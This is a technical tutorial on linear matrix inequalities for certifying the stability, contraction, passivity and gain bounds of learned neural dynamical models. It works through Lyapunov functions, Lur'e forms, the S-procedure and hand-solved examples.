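# Linear matrix inequalities for certifying the stability and robustness of learned dynamical models

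## Stability, dissipation and linear matrix inequalities: the background

A dynamical model is a rule that gives the next state of a system from its present state and its input. Engineers who cannot derive that rule from physics, or find it too laborious to derive, fit it to recorded data instead, often using a neural network as the flexible part of the rule. In *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021) fitted such models to vibration measurements of an F-16 aircraft on the ground. In *Dynamic state feedback controller and observer design for dynamic artificial neural network*, Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022) designed controllers from such models, with the acidity of two tanks in series as a test case.

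A linear matrix inequality (LMI) is a condition on a symmetric matrix whose entries depend on unknown numbers. For many learned models, finding numbers that satisfy the right LMI proves that the model is stable, or that a disturbance at its input can change its output by only a bounded amount. In the simplest case, the proof covers every starting state and input, including those absent from the training data, and requires no simulation of the model.

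In discrete time a learned state-space model has the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), θ),  y(t) = h(x(t), u(t), θ).

The state x is a list of n numbers that the model carries from one step to the next. The input u comes from outside, the output y is what an observer can measure, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. A neural differential equation has the same parts, except that f gives the rate of change dx/dt. The formulas below are for discrete time unless otherwise noted. A prime marks the transpose of a matrix, and [[a, b], [c, d]] lists a matrix row by row.

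### Why a good fit is not enough

Training usually minimises a prediction error over recorded data. *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which f is chosen to minimise the average gap between the measured dx/dt and f(x), and warns that a highly accurate model may not share the original system's dynamical properties. This can happen because the objective does not measure how the model behaves when it runs on its own output.

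A small training error can make the learned model of a stable system unstable. Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) and training returns a coefficient of 1.01 instead of 0.99. Each one-step prediction is off by 2 percent of the state, which measurement noise could easily hide. After 500 steps from x = 1, the true state is about 0.007 and the model's is about 145.

Manchester and colleagues note that it is not uncommon for a fitted model to be unstable even though the system that produced the data is stable. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (2026) lists instability in feedback loops and errors that compound over long simulations among the problems of models that predict well over short horizons. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and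 colleagues (2026) studied models that have to work with a known controller. In their experiments on systems that are unstable without that controller, uncertified models diverged, while their own method, which guarantees a stable loop by construction, identified the systems.

### Lyapunov functions and a two-state example

Take first a model without input, x(t+1) = f(x(t)), with f(0) = 0. It is stable, in the strong sense that matters here, if every trajectory tends to zero. A Lyapunov function proves this. It is a function V of the state, positive everywhere except at zero, that falls along every trajectory:

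V(x) − V(f(x)) ≥ ε|x|² for all x, with some ε > 0.

To prove this, we sum the inequality over the steps of a trajectory. The intermediate values of V cancel, so the sum of all |x(t)|² is at most V(x(0))/ε. Since this sum is finite, |x(t)|² must shrink to zero. The method is attractive, as Willems (2007) stresses in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, because the condition involves only f and V and can be checked without knowing the trajectories.

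The usual candidate is quadratic, V(x) = x'Px. The symmetric matrix P has to be positive definite, which means that v'Pv > 0 for every nonzero vector v; the shorthand is P > 0. For a linear model x(t+1) = Ax(t), the drop in V over one step is x'(P − A'PA)x, so the Lyapunov condition turns into two conditions on matrices:

P > 0 and P − A'PA > 0.

For linear models this test is exact: such a P exists if and only if the model is stable.

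Let A = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]]. The obvious first candidate for V, the squared length of the state (P = I, the identity matrix), fails because it can increase. The largest eigenvalue of A'A is about 1.46, so in the worst direction the squared length grows by about 46 percent in one step. Starting from x = (0, 1), the squared lengths are 1, 1.25, 1.06 and 0.58. The state eventually converges to zero, but it first moves away from it.

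With P = diag(1, 4) the second coordinate counts four times as much, and

P − A'PA = [[0.75, −0.5], [−0.5, 2]].

Its diagonal entries and its determinant, 1.25, are positive, so it is positive definite and the model is stable. Along the same trajectory, V now falls at every step, from 4 to 2, 1.25 and 0.63. From any starting state, V(Ax) is at most about 0.655 V(x), so V loses at least a third of its value at each step.

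A short calculation shows that, among the matrices P = diag(1, p), those with p > 16/9 prove stability and the rest do not. The squared length corresponds to p = 1, so testing it alone would not show whether the model is stable. Since a suitable P is not obvious from A, we have to treat P as an unknown and search for it. For this two-state model, we could instead check the eigenvalues of A, which are both 0.5. A neural network generally has no single matrix whose eigenvalues determine its stability, but we can still search for P.

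### Linear matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

The condition P − A'PA > 0 is an LMI. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, the standard textbook, write the general form as

F(z) = F₀ + z₁F₁ + … + zₘFₘ > 0,

where the symmetric matrices F₀ to Fₘ are known and the numbers z₁ to zₘ are the unknowns. In the stability test the unknowns are the entries of P. A symmetric matrix with n rows has n(n+1)/2 free entries, so the example above has three unknowns and a model with 100 states has 5,050. Several LMIs count as one, because placing them as blocks along the diagonal of a larger matrix gives a single LMI with the same solutions.

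The word "linear" is what makes the search manageable. If two choices of z both satisfy the LMI, so does every point on the line between them, since a weighted average of positive definite matrices is again positive definite. The solutions therefore form a convex set, and a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. A semidefinite program (SDP) adds an objective to the search:

minimise c'z subject to F(z) ≥ 0.

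Here F(z) ≥ 0 means that F(z) is positive semidefinite, that is, v'F(z)v ≥ 0 for every v. If all the matrices are diagonal, the SDP is an ordinary linear program.

The difference between > and ≥ matters because if P > 0 but only P − A'PA ≥ 0, a linear model's trajectories stay bounded but may circle forever without approaching zero.

### Models with inputs: dissipativity, contraction and gain

A Lyapunov function describes a model cut off from its surroundings. Dissipativity extends the idea to models with inputs and outputs. The standard definition, which van der Schaft (2017), in *L2-Gain and Passivity Techniques in Nonlinear Control*, states in continuous time, asks for a non-negative function V of the state, the storage function, whose growth stays within a limit set by a function s of the input and output, the supply rate. Step by step this reads

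V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ s(u(t), y(t)).

Willems illustrates it with an electrical circuit. The storage is the energy in the capacitor and the inductor, the supply rate is voltage times current at the terminals, and the difference between the two sides is the heat that the resistors give off. With the supply rate set to zero, the inequality leaves only the requirement that V never increase, and the storage is then a Lyapunov function in Willems's sense. (He asks only that such a function not rise; convergence to zero needs the stricter fall of the previous section.)

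Nearly all the LMIs for learned models use a quadratic supply rate, which three matrices Q, S and R specify:

s(u, y) = y'Qy + 2y'Su + u'Ru.

The three matrices determine which property the inequality proves. Setting Q = −I, S = 0 and R = g²I gives s = g²|u|² − |y|². If the model starts at the zero state, where the storage is zero, summing the inequality over time shows that the total squared output is at most g² times the total squared input, so g bounds the model's gain. Setting Q = 0, S = I/2 and R = 0 gives s = y'u, and the property is then called passivity. Circuits of ordinary resistors, capacitors and inductors are passive. Passivity is useful because two passive systems connected in parallel or in negative feedback form another passive system.

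For a linear model, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) with y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t), the step to an LMI is short. Insert V(x) = x'Px and the model equations into the dissipation inequality:

(Ax + Bu)'P(Ax + Bu) − x'Px − s(u, Cx + Du) ≤ 0 for all x and u.

The left side is a quadratic form in the stacked vector (x, u), and the matrix of that form depends affinely on P. The inequality holds for all x and u exactly when this matrix is negative semidefinite, which is an LMI in P. The matrix also depends affinely on g², so finding the smallest provable gain is an SDP. For the model x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) with y = x, the LMI can be solved by hand. It has a solution for g = 2, namely P = 2, and none for any smaller g. The bound is tight, because a constant input of 1 drives the output towards 2.

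Both properties so far concern behaviour relative to zero. A learned model will meet inputs that keep it away from zero, and there the comparison of two trajectories is more informative. A model is contracting if, for any two starting states a and b and the same input, the resulting trajectories satisfy

|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ Kαᵗ|a − b|, with K > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1.

The effect of the starting state therefore dies out exponentially, which suits learned models because their users rarely know the true starting state. Manchester and colleagues, who take the idea from a 1998 paper by Lohmiller and Slotine, show how much this property can differ from boundedness, using the example of a standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations. The network's state never leaves a bounded region, but two nearby trajectories in that region may separate rapidly and behave chaotically. The distinction disappears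 for linear models, because the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation as a single trajectory without input.

The incremental gain applies the same comparison to inputs. A model has incremental gain at most g if any two inputs, from the same starting state, give outputs with

Σ|yᵃ(t) − yᵇ(t)|² ≤ g² Σ|uᵃ(t) − uᵇ(t)|²

over every stretch of time from the start. Another name for g is a Lipschitz bound, and Meroi and colleagues define the quantity for other ways of measuring signals as well. To prove such a bound, one writes the dissipation inequality for differences, with storage Δx'PΔx and supply rate g²|Δu|² − |Δy|². The sum over time then gives the result exactly as before. An ordinary gain bound says nothing about a small change to a large input, which is why work on robustness to perturbed inputs uses the incremental one.

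### The Schur complement and the S-procedure

Two pieces of algebra turn up in almost every derivation of an LMI for a neural model. The Schur complement removes an inverse or a product from a matrix inequality, at the price of a larger matrix:

[[X, Y], [Y', Z]] > 0 if and only if Z > 0 and X − YZ⁻¹Y' > 0.

The Schur complement lemma follows from completing the square, which splits the quadratic form of the block matrix [[X, Y], [Y', Z]] into a square weighted by Z and a remainder weighted by X − YZ⁻¹Y'. With X = Z = P and Y = A'P, the lemma turns the two stability conditions P > 0 and P − A'PA > 0 into the single LMI [[P, A'P], [PA, P]] > 0. This replaces the product A'PA, in which A appears twice, with off-diagonal blocks that each contain A once. The change makes little difference when A is known, but it matters much more when the model's weights are also unknowns.

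The S-procedure deals with side conditions. Suppose that v'T₀v has to be non-negative, but only for those v that also satisfy v'T₁v ≥ 0, …, v'Tₖv ≥ 0. It is enough to find numbers τ₁, …, τₖ ≥ 0 with

T₀ − τ₁T₁ − … − τₖTₖ ≥ 0.

This holds because v'T₀v is then at least a sum of terms that the side conditions make non-negative. The condition is an LMI in the numbers τ, and also in T₀ if that matrix contains unknowns. Knight (2008), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*, describes the procedure as a Lagrangian relaxation, with the τ as Lagrange multipliers.

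With a single side condition, a suitable τ exists whenever the original statement is true, provided some v satisfies the condition strictly. Boyd and colleagues call this "a nontrivial fact". When there are several side conditions, the numbers τ may not exist even if the original statement is true. A neural model has at least one side condition per neuron, from the limits on the slope of its activation function, so the single-condition result usually doesn't apply. This is one source of conservatism, the gap between what is true of a model and what a certificate can prove.

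In one proof, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues use the S-procedure to include the bounds on the activation functions, and then apply a Schur complement to lower the order of the resulting inequality.

### From Lyapunov to recurrent networks

Lyapunov introduced his functions in his 1892 doctoral dissertation. He showed that the linear differential equation dx/dt = Ax is stable exactly when some P > 0 satisfies A'P + PA < 0, which is the continuous-time counterpart of the test above. He could also find such a P by fixing the right-hand side and solving the resulting linear equations. The same method works on the two-state example, where P − A'PA = I gives P ≈ [[1.33, 0.89], [0.89, 4.30]]. In the 1940s Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union took up the harder problem of a linear control system with a nonlinearity in its actuator. According to Boyd and colleagues' history, they checked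 the resulting conditions by hand, which limited them to systems of second or third order. In the early 1960s Yakubovich, Popov and Kalman found graphical tests for larger systems. These tests did not extend usefully to systems with more than one nonlinearity, such as neural networks, which have one in every neuron.

Willems discussed the LMI in a 1971 paper on optimal control, where he wrote that its "basic importance" seemed "to be largely unappreciated" and wondered whether algorithms could exploit it. His theory of dissipative systems followed a year later. *Dissipative dynamical systems Part II* (Willems, 1972) treated linear systems with quadratic supply rates, for which the search for a storage function becomes an LMI. The algorithms came a decade later, when Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii (1982) posed the Lur'e problem with several nonlinearities as a convex optimisation over LMIs and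 solved it by computer. Karmarkar published a fast method for linear programs in 1984, and in 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods, which approach the optimum from inside the set of solutions, for LMIs. By 1994 Boyd and colleagues regarded the control problems that reduce to LMIs as solved. Whether that still holds at the size of a modern network depends on how much computation the solver needs.

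This literature covered recurrent networks well before deep learning. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, put many discrete-time recurrent networks into one common form and gave sufficient conditions for their stability. For continuous time, Suykens and Vandewalle (1997), in *Absolute stability and dissipativity of continuous time multilayer recurrent neural networks*, derived a matrix inequality for networks with two hidden layers and a dissipativity condition that covers passivity and finite gain. Steil and Ritter (1999), in *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent neural networks subject to on-line adaptation*, let the weights vary during operation and used interior-point software to maximise the range of variation they could prove safe. Knight later observed that an LMI condition of Steil's was identical to a condition for Lur'e systems in the 1994 textbook,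 and found this unsurprising because these networks are Lur'e systems.

Most of this early work tested existing networks, although Suykens and colleagues also wanted to impose stability. In *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems* (2023), Xu and Sivaranjani wrote that no technique was known for imposing dissipativity during training, so they trained first and adjusted the weights afterwards. That claim was probably too strong, because two years earlier Manchester and colleagues had described recurrent models that keep an incremental gain bound, which is dissipativity for one particular supply rate, under unconstrained training. The 2026 work on dissipativity by construction also keeps a deep discrete-time network incrementally dissipative throughout training, by constraining its parameters.

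## From a neural model to a matrix inequality

For a linear model, one substitution turns the dissipation inequality into an LMI, because every term is quadratic in the state and the input. If the next state contains an activation function such as ReLU or tanh, the drop in x'Px is no longer a quadratic form in x. The usual remedy is to treat each neuron's output as another variable, alongside the state and the input. The inequality is then quadratic again, but the proof also needs a limit on how steeply the activation function can rise or fall, which relates the new variables to the old ones.

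### The Lur'e form

The first step gathers all the activation functions in one place. A model in Lur'e form is a linear system in feedback with a bank of scalar nonlinearities:

x(t+1) = Ax + B₁w + B₂u + b₁,

v = C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u + b₂,

y = C₂x + D₂₁w + D₂₂u + b₃,

w = σ(v).

All signals on the right-hand sides are taken at time t. The vector v contains the inputs of the q neurons, and w contains their outputs. The activation function σ acts on each entry separately. Training adjusts the matrices and the biases b₁, b₂ and b₃. In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) built a model class on this form and showed that it contains all stable linear models, deep feedforward networks and several earlier families of contracting recurrent networks. Later work from 2023 and 2026 on continuous time and on feedback loops starts from the same equations or a close variant.

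The plain recurrent network x(t+1) = σ(Wx + Bu) fits with A = 0, B₁ = I, C₁ = W and D₁₂ = B. A deep network takes a little more work. Suppose that the state passes through three layers at every time step:

z₁ = σ(W₁x + Wᵤu), z₂ = σ(W₂z₁), z₃ = σ(W₃z₂), x(t+1) = Bz₃,

with the biases left out for brevity. Stack the outputs of all three layers in one vector, w = (z₁, z₂, z₃). The first layer reads the state and the input, so C₁ = [[W₁], [0], [0]] and D₁₂ = [[Wᵤ], [0], [0]]. The later layers read other neurons, and the matrix D₁₁ carries those connections:

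D₁₁ = [[0, 0, 0], [W₂, 0, 0], [0, W₃, 0]].

Only the last layer feeds the next state, so B₁ = [0, 0, B] and A = 0. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* uses this stacking for a network of any depth. Here q is the total number of neurons across all layers, so three layers of 64 neurons give q = 192.

Because w appears on both sides of the equations, they may have no solution for w, or several, when D₁₁ is general. The stacked network has exactly one solution because its D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below the diagonal, so a forward pass can compute the layers one after another. For other choices of D₁₁, uniqueness follows from the LMI.

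### Differences and slopes

Next, take two trajectories a and b of the same model and write Δx = xᵃ − xᵇ, and likewise for the other signals. The biases cancel:

Δx(t+1) = AΔx + B₁Δw + B₂Δu,

Δv = C₁Δx + D₁₁Δw + D₁₂Δu,

Δy = C₂Δx + D₂₁Δw + D₂₂Δu.

This cancellation matters because non-zero biases can shift the equilibrium or leave the model without one, as Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. If there is no equilibrium, a stability test for a fixed point cannot be applied, but two trajectories can still be compared.

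The only nonlinear relation left is the one between Δv and Δw. For ReLU and tanh, the slope of any chord lies between 0 and 1, so for each neuron i

0 ≤ Δwᵢ/Δvᵢ ≤ 1.

In other words, the change in a neuron's output has the same sign as the change in its input and is no larger. A single product expresses both limits:

Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

If the chord has slope s, the left side equals s(1 − s)Δvᵢ², which is non-negative exactly when s lies between 0 and 1. For a single neuron, the quadratic inequality is therefore equivalent to the slope restriction.

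Each neuron supplies one such inequality. Multiply the i-th by 2λᵢ, with λᵢ ≥ 0, and add them up. With Λ = diag(λ₁, …, λ_q), the result is the slope inequality

2Δw'Λ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

The numbers λᵢ are the multipliers of the S-procedure. They are unknowns, and the solver decides how heavily the proof leans on each neuron.

For slopes between general limits a and b, the product becomes (Δwᵢ − aΔvᵢ)(bΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) used this form to bound the sensitivity of feedforward networks. Later authors extended this early result to models with a state. The 2019 paper states that every activation function used in deep learning has a ≥ 0, which is no longer true because GELU, common in transformers, has slopes from about −0.13 to 1.13. The inequality still holds with those limits, but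 a proof that assumes a = 0 and b = 1 does not cover GELU.

Simplifying the inequality widens the slope limits. The training method of *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* starts from general limits a ≥ 0 and b, then drops the term that contains the product ab, which amounts to assuming slopes between 0 and a + b. For a leaky ReLU with slopes 0.1 and 1, the proof therefore has to cover all slopes from 0 to 1.1. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2021), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, instead narrow the scope by certifying quadratic bounds that hold only over a region of interest.

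Certificates for differences of trajectories keep Λ diagonal because, as Revay and colleagues warn, multipliers that link pairs of neurons are not valid for such differences. Fazlyab and colleagues used these multipliers on the grounds that all neurons share the same σ, treating Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ and Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ as the input and output of another slope-restricted function. Two ReLU neurons give a counterexample. Suppose the input of the first rises from 0 to 1, so that Δv₁ = Δw₁ = 1, and the input of the second rises from −3 to −1, so that Δv₂ = 2 and Δw₂ = 0. Then Δv₁ − Δv₂ = −1 and Δw₁ − Δw₂ = 1, which gives a slope of −1, outside the range [0, 1] allowed for ReLU.

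### The contraction inequality

Contraction compares trajectories with the same input, so set Δu = 0 and take V = Δx'PΔx as the measure of distance. We want V to fall at every step, for every Δx and every Δw that the slope restriction permits. By the S-procedure it is enough that

V(t) − V(t+1) − 2Δw'Λ(Δv − Δw) > 0

for all Δx and Δw that are not both zero, with no further condition linking the two. Whenever Δw really comes from the neurons, the subtracted term is non-negative, so V(t) − V(t+1) has to be positive.

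It remains to insert the linear equations for Δx(t+1) and Δv and to collect terms. The left side is a quadratic form in (Δx, Δw), and it is positive exactly when

[[P, −C₁'Λ], [−ΛC₁, M]] − [A, B₁]'P[A, B₁] > 0, with M = 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁'Λ.

This is the contraction LMI of Revay and colleagues. The upper-left P comes from V(t), the product with P in the middle from V(t+1), and everything containing Λ from the neurons. (In their printed proof, the slope term bounds V(t+1) − V(t) with the wrong sign, but the LMI is correct.)

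With the weights fixed, the matrix is affine in P and Λ, so the search for a certificate is an SDP. If the weights were also unknown, products such as ΛC₁ would mean the matrix was no longer affine in the unknowns. The SDP now has one unknown per neuron in addition to the entries of P. For a model with 10 states and the three layers of 64 neurons, this gives 55 + 192 = 247 unknowns and a matrix with 202 rows.

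The strict inequality implies exponential convergence as well as a decrease in V. Since the matrix is positive definite, V(t) − V(t+1) is at least ε|Δx|² for some ε > 0, and therefore at least a fixed fraction of V(t). If the inequality still holds when the upper-left P is replaced by α²P, then V(t+1) ≤ α²V(t). The distance between the trajectories after t steps is then at most Kαᵗ times the initial distance, where K² is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P.

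The same LMI also implies that the neuron equations have at most one solution w for given x and u. Its lower-right block can be positive definite only if M > 0. If two vectors w solved the equations for the same x and u, their difference Δw would satisfy Δv = D₁₁Δw, and the slope inequality would become −Δw'MΔw ≥ 0. Since M > 0, Δw must be zero. Manchester and colleagues give this argument for uniqueness and note that a separate contraction argument proves existence.

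### Adding the supply rate

For a model with inputs and outputs, V may grow, but by no more than the quadratic supply rate s(Δu, Δy). The recipe stays the same. Subtract the slope inequality, and ask that

s(Δu, Δy) − V(t+1) + V(t) − 2Δw'Λ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0

for all Δx, Δw and Δu. Collecting terms gives the dissipativity LMI:

[[P, −C₁'Λ, C₂'S], [−ΛC₁, M, D₂₁'S − ΛD₁₂], [S'C₂, S'D₂₁ − D₁₂'Λ, R + S'D₂₂ + D₂₂'S]] − [A, B₁, B₂]'P[A, B₁, B₂] + [C₂, D₂₁, D₂₂]'Q[C₂, D₂₁, D₂₂] ≥ 0.

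The matrix is also affine in Q, S and R, so the solver can search over them together with P and Λ. The earlier choices also apply to differences, with (−I, 0, g²I) for a gain bound and (0, I/2, 0) for passivity. Stricter forms of passivity subtract a margin from the supply, either ν|Δu|², which gives R = −νI, or ν|Δy|², which gives Q = −νI.

Published formulas differ in ways that can cause mistakes. Revay and colleagues write the transpose of the S used here. They also divide the gain condition by g, so their Q is −(1/g)I, their R is gI, and their P and Λ are those above divided by g. Wang and colleagues and Fazlyab and colleagues use g² as the unknown and write the gain bound as its square root. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* prints the Q of the gain case as a positive multiple of I, but the sign should be negative because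 the paper requires Q ≤ 0.

Contraction and finite incremental gain are more closely related than their definitions suggest. If the dissipativity LMI holds strictly and Q ≤ 0, its first two block rows and columns imply the contraction LMI. Conversely, Revay and colleagues prove that every model with a contraction certificate of their kind has some finite incremental gain. Multiplying P and Λ by a large enough number makes the surplus in the contraction LMI outweigh the term |Δy|², and a large enough g then covers the remaining terms in Δu. This g may be very large, which is why most users ask for a specific bound on it.

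Two special cases cover much of the literature. If the model has no state, the rows for Δx disappear and the LMI bounds the sensitivity of an ordinary feedforward network. For one hidden layer, y = W₁σ(W₀u), it reads

[[g²I, −W₀'Λ], [−ΛW₀, 2Λ − W₁'W₁]] ≥ 0,

which is the 2019 result of Fazlyab and colleagues for slopes between 0 and 1.

In the other case, the network has no state but is connected in a loop with a linear system that does. The loop is again in Lur'e form, with A coming from the linear system. Wang and colleagues write out this case and add an uncertain component, such as a saturating actuator or neglected dynamics. Like a neuron, that component enters the LMI through a known inequality about its input and output, times a non-negative multiplier. In their LMI for a network with several layers, each layer shares terms only with adjacent layers, so the slope part has non-zero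 blocks only on and next to the diagonal.

### A gain bound and a passivity test by hand

The earlier example x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) with y = x has no neurons, and P = 2 certifies its true gain of 2. To see why no other P does, write out the LMI for a gain bound g:

[[0.75P − 1, −0.5P], [−0.5P, g² − P]] ≥ 0.

At g = 2 the determinant is −(P − 2)². It is negative for every P except 2, so P = 2 is the only certificate. What the inequality then leaves over is

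4Δu² − Δy² − V(t+1) + V(t) = 0.5(Δx − 2Δu)².

This surplus is zero when Δx = 2Δu, the state that a constant input eventually produces, so the certificate has no slack in the worst case. A looser claim is easier to prove. For g = 3, any P between about 1.42 and 6.33 works. A strict version of the LMI, such as the one Revay and colleagues use, certifies every g above 2 but not 2 itself.

The same model is not passive. Start at x = 0 and apply u = 1 and then u = −1. The outputs are 0 and 1, the sum of yu is −1, and the model has given out energy that it never stored. The LMI detects this at once, because with Q = R = 0 and no direct path from input to output its last diagonal entry is −P. Now let part of the input pass straight to the output, y = x + du. The LMI becomes

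[[0.75P, 0.5 − 0.5P], [0.5 − 0.5P, d − P]] ≥ 0,

and it has a solution exactly when d ≥ 2/3. At d = 2/3 the solution is P = 1/2.

The continuous-time model dx/dt = −x + u with y = x is passive without such a direct path, since V = x²/2 gives dV/dt = −x² + xu ≤ yu. Replacing dx/dt by a finite difference over a step h gives x(t+1) = (1 − h)x(t) + hu(t), and the entry for Δu is again negative. This example illustrates the point in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* that discretising a passive system can destroy its passivity.

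### Continuous time

In a neural differential equation, the first line of the Lur'e form gives dx/dt instead of x(t+1), and the rate of change of V replaces its change over a step:

dV/dt = 2Δx'P(AΔx + B₁Δw + B₂Δu).

The neurons obey the same slope inequality as before. To prove contraction at rate c, meaning that distances shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct), we need dV/dt ≤ −2cV. The LMI is

[[−A'P − PA − 2cP, −PB₁ − C₁'Λ], [−B₁'P − ΛC₁, M]] ≥ 0,

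together with P > 0. Products such as B₁'PB₁, which the discrete-time version contains, do not occur here. For dissipativity, one changes the terms with P in the same way and leaves those with Λ, Q, S and R alone. Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues (2023), in *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, derive both conditions, with strict inequalities. They caution that the discrete-time conditions do not in general guarantee anything about the continuous-time model. Their own guarantee covers the exact solution of the differential equation, and a numerical integrator may lose it.

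A single neuron shows what the multiplier does. Take

dx/dt = −x + σ(−5x),

with slopes between 0 and 1. The neuron has strong feedback, but its sign is helpful: when x rises, σ(−5x) falls or stays put. Here A = −1, B₁ = 1 and C₁ = −5. With P = 1 the LMI becomes

[[2 − 2c, 5λ − 1], [5λ − 1, 2λ]] ≥ 0.

The choice λ = 1/5 makes the off-diagonal entries zero and leaves the diagonal entries 2 − 2c and 0.4, so the LMI holds for every rate up to c = 1. Written out, the proof is short. The rate of change of Δx² is −2Δx² + 2ΔxΔw. With λ = 1/5 the slope inequality reads −2ΔxΔw − 0.4Δw² ≥ 0. Adding it cancels the cross term and gives

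d(Δx²)/dt ≤ −2Δx² − 0.4Δw² ≤ −2Δx²,

which is contraction at rate 1.

No faster decay rate holds for every σ in the class. If the chord of σ has slope s, the difference Δx obeys dΔx/dt = −(1 + 5s)Δx. Decay is slowest when s = 0, as on the flat part of ReLU, because only the −x term then contributes.

If the multiplier λ is 0, the proof does not use the slope restriction, and the LMI fails at every rate above zero. It also fails with λ = 1, which gives the slope restriction too much weight. Values of λ between about 0.084 and 0.476 prove contraction at some positive rate, but only λ = 1/5 proves rate 1.

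Now suppose we know only that the slopes lie between −1 and 1. The slope inequality weakens to Δw² ≤ 25Δx², which no longer includes the sign of the feedback. The best rate that any multiplier can then prove is c = −4, which allows trajectories to separate as fast as e^(4t). No certificate of contraction can exist, because the class includes σ(v) = −v, which has slope −1 and turns the model into dx/dt = 4x. The failure comes from the information we left out about the activation function, and no choice of P could have prevented it.

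### Firing-rate and Hopfield networks

Many recurrent networks have less structure than the full Lur'e form, and their conditions are correspondingly simpler. In a firing-rate network the weights act before the activation function:

dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + Bu), or x(t+1) = σ(Wx + Bu).

In a Hopfield network they act after it:

dx/dt = −x + Wσ(x) + Bu, or x(t+1) = Wσ(x) + Bu.

In *Contracting Neural Networks*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) derive eight conditions, one for each combination of model, time domain and slope range (0 to 1 or −1 to 1). Each condition is the contraction LMI with particular matrices inserted. For the continuous firing-rate network, these are A = −I, B₁ = I and C₁ = W.

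The table gives the conditions in the notation used here, with the signs reversed so that the matrices are negative semidefinite. For symmetric matrices, X ≤ Y means Y − X is positive semidefinite. A network is contracting if some P > 0 and some diagonal Λ > 0 satisfy its condition with α < 1 or c > 0. For slopes between −1 and 1, the slope inequality is Δv'ΛΔv − Δw'ΛΔw ≥ 0, with the factor 2 absorbed into Λ.

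| Model | Slopes | Discrete time, factor α | Continuous time, rate c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate | −1 to 1 | W'ΛW ≤ α²P and P ≤ Λ | [[W'ΛW − 2(1−c)P, P], [P, −Λ]] ≤ 0 |
| Firing-rate | 0 to 1 | [[−α²P, W'Λ], [ΛW, P − 2Λ]] ≤ 0 | [[−2(1−c)P, P + W'Λ], [P + ΛW, −2Λ]] ≤ 0 |
| Hopfield | −1 to 1 | W'PW ≤ Λ and Λ ≤ α²P | [[Λ − 2(1−c)P, PW], [W'P, −Λ]] ≤ 0 |
| Hopfield | 0 to 1 | [[−α²P, Λ], [Λ, W'PW − 2Λ]] ≤ 0 | [[−2(1−c)P, PW + Λ], [W'P + Λ, −2Λ]] ≤ 0 |

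In discrete time with slopes between −1 and 1, the test for both models reduces to whether some diagonal Λ > 0 satisfies W'ΛW < Λ. This is the Lyapunov test for the linear model x(t+1) = Wx(t), except that the Lyapunov matrix must also be diagonal. This requirement makes sense because slopes of −1 allow any neuron's sign to flip, and a diagonal matrix gives the same V after such a flip.

The conditions are nested. Every W that passes for slopes between −1 and 1 also passes for slopes between 0 and 1, with the same P, Λ and rate. For the firing-rate network, the matrix for the narrower slope range equals the matrix for the wider range plus

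[[−W'ΛW, W'Λ], [ΛW, −Λ]],

whose quadratic form is −(WΔx − Δw)'Λ(WΔx − Δw) and therefore never positive. The longer version of the work, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, states this sum the wrong way round, but the inclusion holds.

The neuron with weight −5 has already shown that the inclusion is strict in continuous time. In discrete time it takes two neurons. Let

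W = [[k, k], [−k, −k]], with k > 0.

For slopes between −1 and 1, a certificate exists only if k < 1/2. This limit is correct because slope 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second give a linear model with an eigenvalue of 2k. For slopes between 0 and 1, certificates exist for every k < 1. For example, Λ = I and P = [[0.95, 0.85], [0.85, 0.95]] satisfy the condition at k = 0.9. This limit is also correct, because slopes of 1 and 0 give an eigenvalue of k. The large off-diagonal entries of P are important because, if P were a multiple of the identity and Λ = I, the condition could be satisfied only for k < 1/2.

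Every W that satisfies the discrete-time inequality also satisfies the continuous-time one. Gokhale and colleagues show that a discrete factor α gives a continuous rate of at least (1 − α²)/2. Their proof keeps the same P and Λ and uses the fact that [[P, −P], [−P, P]] is positive semidefinite. Dividing Λ by α improves the rate to 1 − α, so a discrete factor of 0.5 guarantees a continuous rate of 0.5 instead of 0.375.

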